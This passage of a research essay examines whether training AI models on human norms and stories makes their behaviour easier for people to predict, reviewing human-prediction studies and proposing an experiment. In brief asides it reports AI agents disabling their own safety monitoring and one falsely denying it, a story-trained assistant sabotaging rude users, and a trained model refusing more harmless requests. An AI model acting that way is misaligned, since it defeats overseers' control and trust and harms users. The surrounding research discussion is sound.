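The two accuracy figures correspond to different premises of Riedl's argument. If a machine acts as people expect (premise 4), they should predict it well without an explanation. If it also explains itself well (premise 5), they should predict it even better after reading one. A study that reported only the improvement from explanations could therefore rank a machine that acts as people expect below one that acts strangely but describes itself accurately, even if people predicted the first machine better.

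Training a model on familiar norms would plausibly help observers predict its behaviour even when they see no explanations. Discussing their own result, Pres and colleagues similarly suggest that following a vague rule pushed the model towards generic good behaviour, which observers already expect.

But their experiment didn't isolate the effect of norms, and it involved no stories. A comparison model that learned from its own judgements of its responses, without any stated rule, was even easier to predict, at 81.5%. Behaviour training also made the model refuse more harmless requests (10%, up from 1%), which may by itself make a model easier to predict. Gemini has presumably learned much about how AI assistants usually behave, so a model that becomes more typical may be easier for Gemini to predict but not for a person who has rarely used an AI assistant.

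Mayne and colleagues' comparison also can't show whether training on stories or norms affects how predictable a model is. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 64% to 75% across their 18 models, but those models differ in size, developer and almost every part of their training. Researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their training on stories or norms, and have people predict what those models do.

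## When a human manner misleads

People may feel that they know a chatbot because it is polite, gives ordinary reasons and apologises for its mistakes. The most serious objection to Riedl's conclusion is that this manner encourages people to apply their theory of mind to a machine that it doesn't fit.

1. A human manner encourages people to predict a machine as they would predict a person.
2. Many of these predictions are wrong, because the machine does not behave as a person would.
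3. People do not correct their mistakes as they gain experience.

**Conclusion:** the machine feels less alien, but people comprehend it no better than a plainly mechanical one, or comprehend it worse.

Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy based on a few superficial cues. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the same tendency today to seeing faces in clouds. Fluent, responsive text gives people the impression of a mind behind it, and knowing that a computer produced the text may not dispel that impression. They add that such impressions need not always be mistaken, so the objection to a human manner depends on how often they lead to wrong predictions.

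### From one right answer to the next

Someone who sees an AI answer one question correctly will often guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this habit the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate:

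change in belief = b(*x* | *x′*) − b(*x*)

Here b(*x*) is the person's first estimate for question *x*, and b(*x* | *x′*) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question *x′*. The researchers collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, which ranged from chemistry and law to reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. But the changes that did occur were consistent enough for a small language model to learn to predict when they would happen.

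These guesses can make a more capable AI less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both will give the first model only arithmetic problems. The same user may give the second model all three kinds, since a person who knew multivariable calculus would also know single-variable calculus. If the second model gets equal numbers of each kind, it will answer only two-thirds of its problems correctly, while the first model will answer all of its problems correctly.

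Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models, using their trained predictor in place of the public. A model scored higher when predicted confidence was high for its right answers and low for its wrong ones. GPT-4 ranked first, with 0.569 out of 1, when the score was set for users who would trust a model that was more likely right than wrong, but last when it was set for users who needed to be 99% sure.

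The reversal is very small, with all eight scores between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% setting. That setting counts mistakes 99 times as much as correct answers, so these scores imply that people would have been roughly 60% confident in every model's wrong answers. GPT-4's mistakes were therefore about as hard to predict as those of much weaker models.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, traced such errors partly to the assumption that AI struggles with the same problems people do. They gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems, and it answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance.

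The models in both studies are now very old, but later work also finds that language models generalise differently from people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can correctly answer the key questions about a concept without grasping it. For example, we expect a person who defines a sonnet correctly to recognise one, but a model that gives the same definition may fail to. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people and models naturally make "quantitatively and qualitatively quite different" generalisations in a language task. Neither finding shows how well people now predict what models will do.

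### A stranger's hundred tokens

An AI's choices can surprise people as much as its mistakes. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about small sums of money. The same people then predicted what a chatbot would choose for a user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to GPT-4o's average choice. One decision was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

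| Decision | People's choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For the gift to a stranger, it was only a fifth of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's. For the bet, it was even farther from GPT-4o's average than the human average was.

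People also assumed the chatbot shared their preferences, so those who gave away more expected it to give away more too. This fits the proposal in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) that people reason about AI as they do about other people, by projecting their own beliefs onto it.

He and colleagues later had 300 other people predict what their fellow participants would choose. These participants projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their predictions were much more accurate. They expected a gift of 24 tokens when the real average was 20, and 56% cooperation when the real rate was 55%. Projecting one's own tastes therefore works well for predicting people but failed for predicting the machine, as the second premise of the objection says.

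GPT-4o is also an old model, and it had to choose without first reasoning in writing. The participants never talked to it, so its manner can't have caused their mistakes. They may have relied on what they knew about people because they had no better information. To support the first premise, researchers have to vary the manner while keeping the model the same.

### The same AI with and without a name

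In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose whether an AI or a person would answer each of 60 maths problems, and then saw whether the answer was right. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems.

For 59 of the participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". When both groups made a final choice for 20 more problems, 34% of the first group let the AI handle all of them, compared with 15% of the second. Fewer people in the first group chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

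This is the most direct evidence for the objection, because only the presentation differed and the people who saw the humanlike version had a poorer understanding of what the AI was good at. But the groups were small, and the difference in how many chose the best policy was barely statistically significant. The mistake also made little difference, since giving the AI all 20 problems would produce about 13 correct answers instead of about 14.

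Human standards can also make people trust an AI too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were less reasonable, such as recommending a brand of baby food. After seeing reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were in fact very useful, so a strange mistake was poor evidence that it was a bad adviser.

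### Companion, tool or machine

People also form expectations from what others tell them about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 American adults either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three videos had the same introduction, narrator and account of how language models learn from data. One then explained how the models produce text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

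| Type of capacity | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two kinds of rating by about half a point. It also made language models seem slightly more humanlike (2.62, against 2.15 in the other groups). But its viewers trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31, against 4.77).

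Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found a similar effect on the ratings. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. The video did not significantly change how often they accepted Theta's answer, which was about 75% of the time in every group.

The one exception was answers in which Theta contradicted itself, for example by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People accepted 62% of these answers overall, but viewers of the machine video accepted only 57%. Their extra caution could not have helped them much in this experiment, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, but it would probably help outside the laboratory.

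So a short video can change what people believe about an AI's mind without much changing what they do. Chen and colleagues varied only what people heard about AI, not how the AI talked, and nobody had to predict Theta's next answer.

A 2026 review by Freire and colleagues cites a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study measured a correlation, so it can't show that these beliefs caused people to take the advice. The review also cites three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people. Faulty AI advice made people less accurate than having no AI, yet consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test whether a human manner contributed to this.

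In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) cites user studies in which humanlike cues in an interface changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk. He distinguishes an AI's competence at a task from its agency. Fluent writing may be good evidence that a model can write, but it is not evidence that the model has the beliefs and desires a person who wrote that way would have.

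### If the conduct matches the manner

A defender of Riedl can reply that a human manner misleads people only when the machine behaves differently from a person. Figures from He et al. support this. Participants expected GPT-4o to give a stranger 32 tokens on average. If it had given 27, as people did, the participants' prediction would have been off by about 5 tokens instead of 17.

However, an AI that becomes only somewhat more humanlike may leave its users worse off. He and colleagues prove this with a simple model of a user who decides whether to let an AI choose. If the AI chooses, the user's loss is the square of the distance between that choice and what the user would want. Suppose the user thinks the AI is half as far off as it really is, and loses 1 point on average when deciding quickly alone.

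| AI's real distance from the user's wishes | Loss the user expects | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | (2.1 / 2)² ≈ 1.10 | 2.1² = 4.41 |
| 1.9 | (1.9 / 2)² ≈ 0.90 | 1.9² = 3.61 |

The user rejects the first AI and loses 1 point, but accepts the second, better AI and loses 3.61 points. Training on stories seems likely to produce this kind of partial improvement, since it makes a model behave more like a human but not exactly like one.

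Developers may not want an assistant to match human behavior exactly. GPT-4o gave away more than people did, and many users might prefer an assistant that is more generous than a typical person, but they would still need to know that it is.

More capable models seem to suit Dennett's intentional stance better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a statistical model inferred a language model's beliefs and used them to predict decisions it had not yet seen. The decisions of weaker models followed the inferred beliefs only loosely. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever the belief passed a certain threshold, as a consistent agent would. This is encouraging, but the statistical model had many examples to learn from. A lay person may find the same language model harder to predict, especially if its beliefs or threshold are unusual.

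A model trained on human writing can still behave in ways that even its developer doesn't understand. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

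An assistant can also keep its familiar manner while its conduct changes. The story-trained assistant, for example, stayed friendly while it sabotaged rude users. When the manner stays the same, users have no reason to change what they expect the assistant to do.

### Learning where the likeness ends

Another reply is that people will get used to AI. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. After a failure, the students checked the output more carefully, changed their prompts or stopped giving the model that kind of task. They also switched between treating it as a tool and as something like a person. This suggests that users do adjust how they treat AI, but the interviews can't show whether they adjust correctly.

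Chen and colleagues found that using Theta's answers weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who rated the AI's cognitive capacities after the factual questions averaged 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used it. Ratings also fell in the tool group, so experience with the AI may simply have made people less impressed.

He et al. found no sign that experienced users predicted GPT-4o better than inexperienced ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment, found that people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

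These results may differ because people received different feedback. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and even in the humanlike group just over half reached the best policy. Someone who lets an assistant choose a pension fund may not find out for decades whether it took more risk than they would have.

Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute for such feedback. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves barely track how they behave, and that the average behaviour of other models predicts a model's behaviour much better. If so, experience with one assistant may help people predict the next, provided they saw what the first one did and didn't rely only on what it said about itself.

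### A machine that looks like one

The remaining reply is a partial concession. If a human manner creates false expectations, developers could make their systems openly artificial. The black-box version in the maths experiment supports this option, and the extra caution of people who had watched the machine video supports it more weakly.

An AI may not need to fail in human ways either. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that drew ten diagrams and got some wrong. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

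The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a person who could draw the complex ones would find the simple ones easy. But the average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents, which was not a statistically significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is easy to see, much as they accept a calculator that can't hold a conversation. Both patterns in the experiment were about equally easy to see, so this suggestion still needs to be tested. The parents who gave up on Dewey saw only a few strange answers, with no pattern they could have used to predict when to expect more.

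A mechanical description can mislead people too. Zhicheng Lin warns that slogans such as "just autocomplete" reduce a complete account of the system to one true fact about its training. Someone who believes the slogan may not expect an AI to search a database, act on the result and correct its own plan, although current agents do this routinely.

Riedl's proposal could still largely hold despite this concession, because a developer could teach an assistant human norms without making it seem human. In the maths experiment, the name and the typing effect were likewise separate from the AI's answers. A pharmacy robot can pay for the medicine without having a name or presenting itself as a companion. The rationales that Riedl recommended are harder to defend, because they are meant to sound like what a person would say.

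## How the claim could be tested

Nobody appears to have tested Riedl's conclusion directly. A direct test would have people predict the behavior of several versions of one AI that differ only in how they learned human norms. Researchers have already tried most parts of this test separately and could combine them in a single experiment.

### Four versions of one model

The researchers would choose a few hundred norms, such as that a guest who expects to be late should phone the host. They would then train four copies of the same base model, each on different material.

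| Version | Training material | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | People follow the norms and think about why | Stuck in traffic, Ana pictures her friend keeping the rice warm, and phones him |
| Bare rules | The same norms, without characters or reasons | "Guests who expect to be late should phone the host" |
| Neutral text | Text of equal length that conveys none of the norms | An account of how engineers time traffic lights |
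| Matched explanations | Neutral text, then practice at explaining its own choices accurately | It says that it phones only if it will be over ten minutes late, and its choices confirm this |

All four would then go through the same short training in conversation.

Comparing the story version with the bare-rule version separates the effect of the narrative from the effect of the norms it contains. The neutral version shows what further training does by itself. Kutasov and colleagues had no such control when they tested 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. They compared the result with a model that had skipped this training stage, so some of the improvement might have come from training on extra text of any kind.

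A rule takes fewer words than a story, so the researchers would have to restate each rule in many ways to make the texts equally long. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) faced a similar problem because the two kinds of training it compared had used different amounts of data. It repeated the comparison with 4,000 examples of each kind and again with 7,049, and concluded that the amount of training did not explain the difference in results.

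For the version with matched explanations, the researchers could use Hase and Potts's method, which suits this experiment because it aims to change how a model describes its behaviour and not the behaviour itself. Hase and Potts added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They rewarded the model for acknowledging when a hint had changed its answer, and for not attributing the answer to the hint when it hadn't. The model could still follow hints. This training raised another model's score at detecting the influence of hints by 35 points, compared with a 2-point gain on general questions.

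Stories contain reasons as well as narrative, so if the version trained on stories does better than the one trained on bare rules, either the reasons or the narrative could be responsible. A fifth version, trained on rules with their reasons in plain prose, would help to separate the two effects.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran something close to this part of the test. They trained three versions of a model, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said only that the constitution assigned the rules, and the third derived the other rules from American interests. When asked to explain their choices, the second and third models each cited the reason they had learned. Otherwise the three behaved much alike, even after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. The researchers didn't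 ask anyone to predict what the models would do, but the results suggest that reasons may do little to make a model's behaviour more predictable, although they might still make its explanations more useful.

Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell a small effect of the constitution from chance variation between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows why this matters. It paired training sets that cause misconduct with harmless ones that had the same prompts and format. On its measure of how far training had shifted behaviour, the harmful sets scored 0.233, but one model trained on harmless code scored 0.275. No other control exceeded 0.090. Researchers testing the claim should therefore train each version about five times and divide the participants among the copies.

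Recruiting more people can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose random variation between training runs makes a version's predictability vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers train each version only once, the difference between two versions has a standard error of at least 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, however many people take part. Training each version five times lowers that minimum to about 1.9 points.

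### Twenty predictions per person

Half of the participants for each version would see its explanations and half would not, making eight groups. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the more usual procedure, in which the same observer predicts each answer first without the explanation and then with it. Separate groups require more participants, but they prevent improvement from practice from being mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

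Each participant would begin by reading ten earlier decisions by one version. Hase and Bansal used 16 examples in one of their tests and did not let people look back at them, and some people found it hard to remember what they had learned. Here they could look back. They would then predict 20 new choices between two options, five of each kind:

- **Ordinary social situations**, such as whether to phone the host.
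- **Conflicts between norms**, such as whether to be honest or kind when the host asks about a burnt dinner.
- **Technical tasks**, such as which of two spreadsheet formulas gives the right total.
- **Errors**, meaning technical or factual questions that the version gets wrong.

The technical tasks also serve as a control. Norms about guests should not make spreadsheet answers easier to predict, so if the story version also does better on these tasks, something other than the norms probably explains its advantage.

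Participants would state their confidence in each prediction and, at the end, rate how well they understood the AI. In some cases they would also pick which of four features decided the version's choice. The researchers would find the correct answer beforehand by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the version. Hong and Roth also had people write a sentence or two on how they reached each guess, which is worth copying because it helps show whether a correct guess came from the explanation or from expecting the same answer as last time.

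A pilot could help researchers choose the cases. Vafa and colleagues used early responses to find more informative pairs of questions, because most random pairs didn't change what people expected of the AI. The researchers should settle on the cases before they know which version people predict best. They should also run each case several times, since people can't reliably predict a version that keeps changing its answer.

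The participants should come from at least two cultures. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) examined over 200 user studies and found that most lacked a diverse sample, showed no awareness that explanations vary between cultures, and generalised too widely. Comparing two countries would also test Riedl's idea more sharply. If the stories convey Chilean norms, they should help people in Chile predict the AI more than they help people in South Korea. If that version of the AI became equally predictable in both countries, this would suggest that shared culture was not the cause.

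### Conformity and competence

A ninth group would see none of the versions. They would predict only what "a decent person" would choose in the same cases, and the researchers would score their predictions against all four versions.

Suppose participants correctly predict 75% of the story version's choices and 65% of the neutral version's. If the decent-person group scores 74% and 64%, nearly all of the ten-point rise comes from the story version conforming more closely to what people expect of any decent person, in line with premise 4. But the participants have learned almost nothing about this particular AI, and they will probably be wrong when it departs from ordinary decency.

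Psychologists make the same distinction when they study how well people judge one another. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* defines normative accuracy as seeing how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy as seeing how they differ. It adds that the average profile is usually flattering. Someone who guesses that a stranger is more kind than cruel will usually be right without learning anything about the stranger. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* warns that such general knowledge can inflate measures of accuracy, and statistically separates normative from distinctive accuracy.

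To measure distinctive accuracy here, the researchers need cases in which a version's answer differs from the decent-person answer. They could find them by adapting the three questions that *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model about each dilemma: whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The researchers could ask people the first two questions and each version the third, then include cases where the answers conflict.

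A more accurate model can also seem more comprehensible than it is. If the story version answers 90% of technical questions correctly and the neutral version 70%, someone who always predicts the correct answer will score 90% and 70% without understanding either. The researchers should therefore compare versions that do equally well on standard tasks. They should also balance right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did, so that always predicting the correct answer succeeds only half the time. Five technical questions answered correctly and five answered incorrectly would achieve this. Where possible, the errors should be ones that all four versions make, because otherwise one group may get easier questions than another.

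### What each result would mean

| Accuracy of predictions | Other results | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for stories than for bare rules or neutral text | People name causes better and outperform the decent-person group | Riedl's claim |
| Equal for stories and bare rules, and higher than for neutral text | The same | A weaker claim: norms help, but stories add nothing |
| Higher for stories, but the decent-person group does equally well | People name causes no better | Premise 4 only: the AI is more conventional, but people know no more about it |
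| No higher for stories | Confidence and perceived understanding rise | The objection that a human manner misleads |
| Highest for matched explanations, when people see them | People name causes better | Accurate explanations matter more than shared norms |

The results may depend on the situation. Stories could make a version easier to predict at a dinner party but harder to predict when it errs, because people who see it act like a considerate guest would also expect it to be good at arithmetic. The claim would then hold in familiar situations, and the objection would hold in the others.

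The researchers should report accuracy for the groups with and without explanations, because accuracy without explanations tests premise 4 and the improvement from adding them tests premise 5.

### How many people

Hong and Roth's participants predicted about 61% of answers correctly without explanations, so 60% is a reasonable starting point. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

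n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

Twenty judgements by one person are not independent, because some people are better at this than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.05, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,860 judgements, or 143 people. If the correlation is 0.10, each group needs about 213 people.

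Nine groups of 143 make 1,287 people, or 2,574 if each country has a full sample. Vafa and colleagues paid $2.50 for a survey that typically took 12 minutes. At that rate, paying 2,574 people for 20 minutes each would cost about $11,000, which need not be a serious obstacle.

Earlier studies with people were much smaller. Hase and Bansal had 179 to 288 responses per explanation method in each of their two types of test, with margins of error of about 8 to 12 points. Hong and Roth collected 700 predictions in each phase. Reliably detecting a rise as small as the 2 points they found would take about 900 people per group in this design.

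A group of 143 people would supply only 715 judgements on any one kind of case, enough to detect a rise of about 8 points but not a much smaller one. Finding no difference also wouldn't be enough to show that stories add nothing. Even if the story and bare-rule versions had exactly equal results, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way.

With so many groups and measures, some differences may appear by chance. Six independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false finding. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, perhaps stories against rules without explanations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for registering such plans. It argues that experiments on AI give researchers extra room to try different choices until one produces the result they want. In this experiment, those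 choices could include the wording of the cases and the base model.

### Long use, new models and machine judges

Twenty predictions in twenty minutes may not show how well someone can predict an assistant they have used for a year. Some participants could use their version for a month and then predict new cases. If the neutral version had become as predictable as the story version by then, familiarity with the AI would have substituted for shared norms. Choices between two options are also simpler than a long task with tools, so some cases should come from records of the versions doing such tasks.

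A result may not last through the next stage of a model's training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs made it behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and materials, so researchers need to retest the predictions after each later stage of training.

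Replacing the participants with language models would make the test much cheaper, but the result might depend on which model the researchers chose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to explain their behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which tried to predict that behaviour. The explanations produced after training helped the weaker observers but hurt the stronger ones, apparently because they were confident and specific but often wrong. Nobody knows which of these observers a person most resembles. Models could still help in the pilot, for example by finding cases too easy to be worth showing to people.
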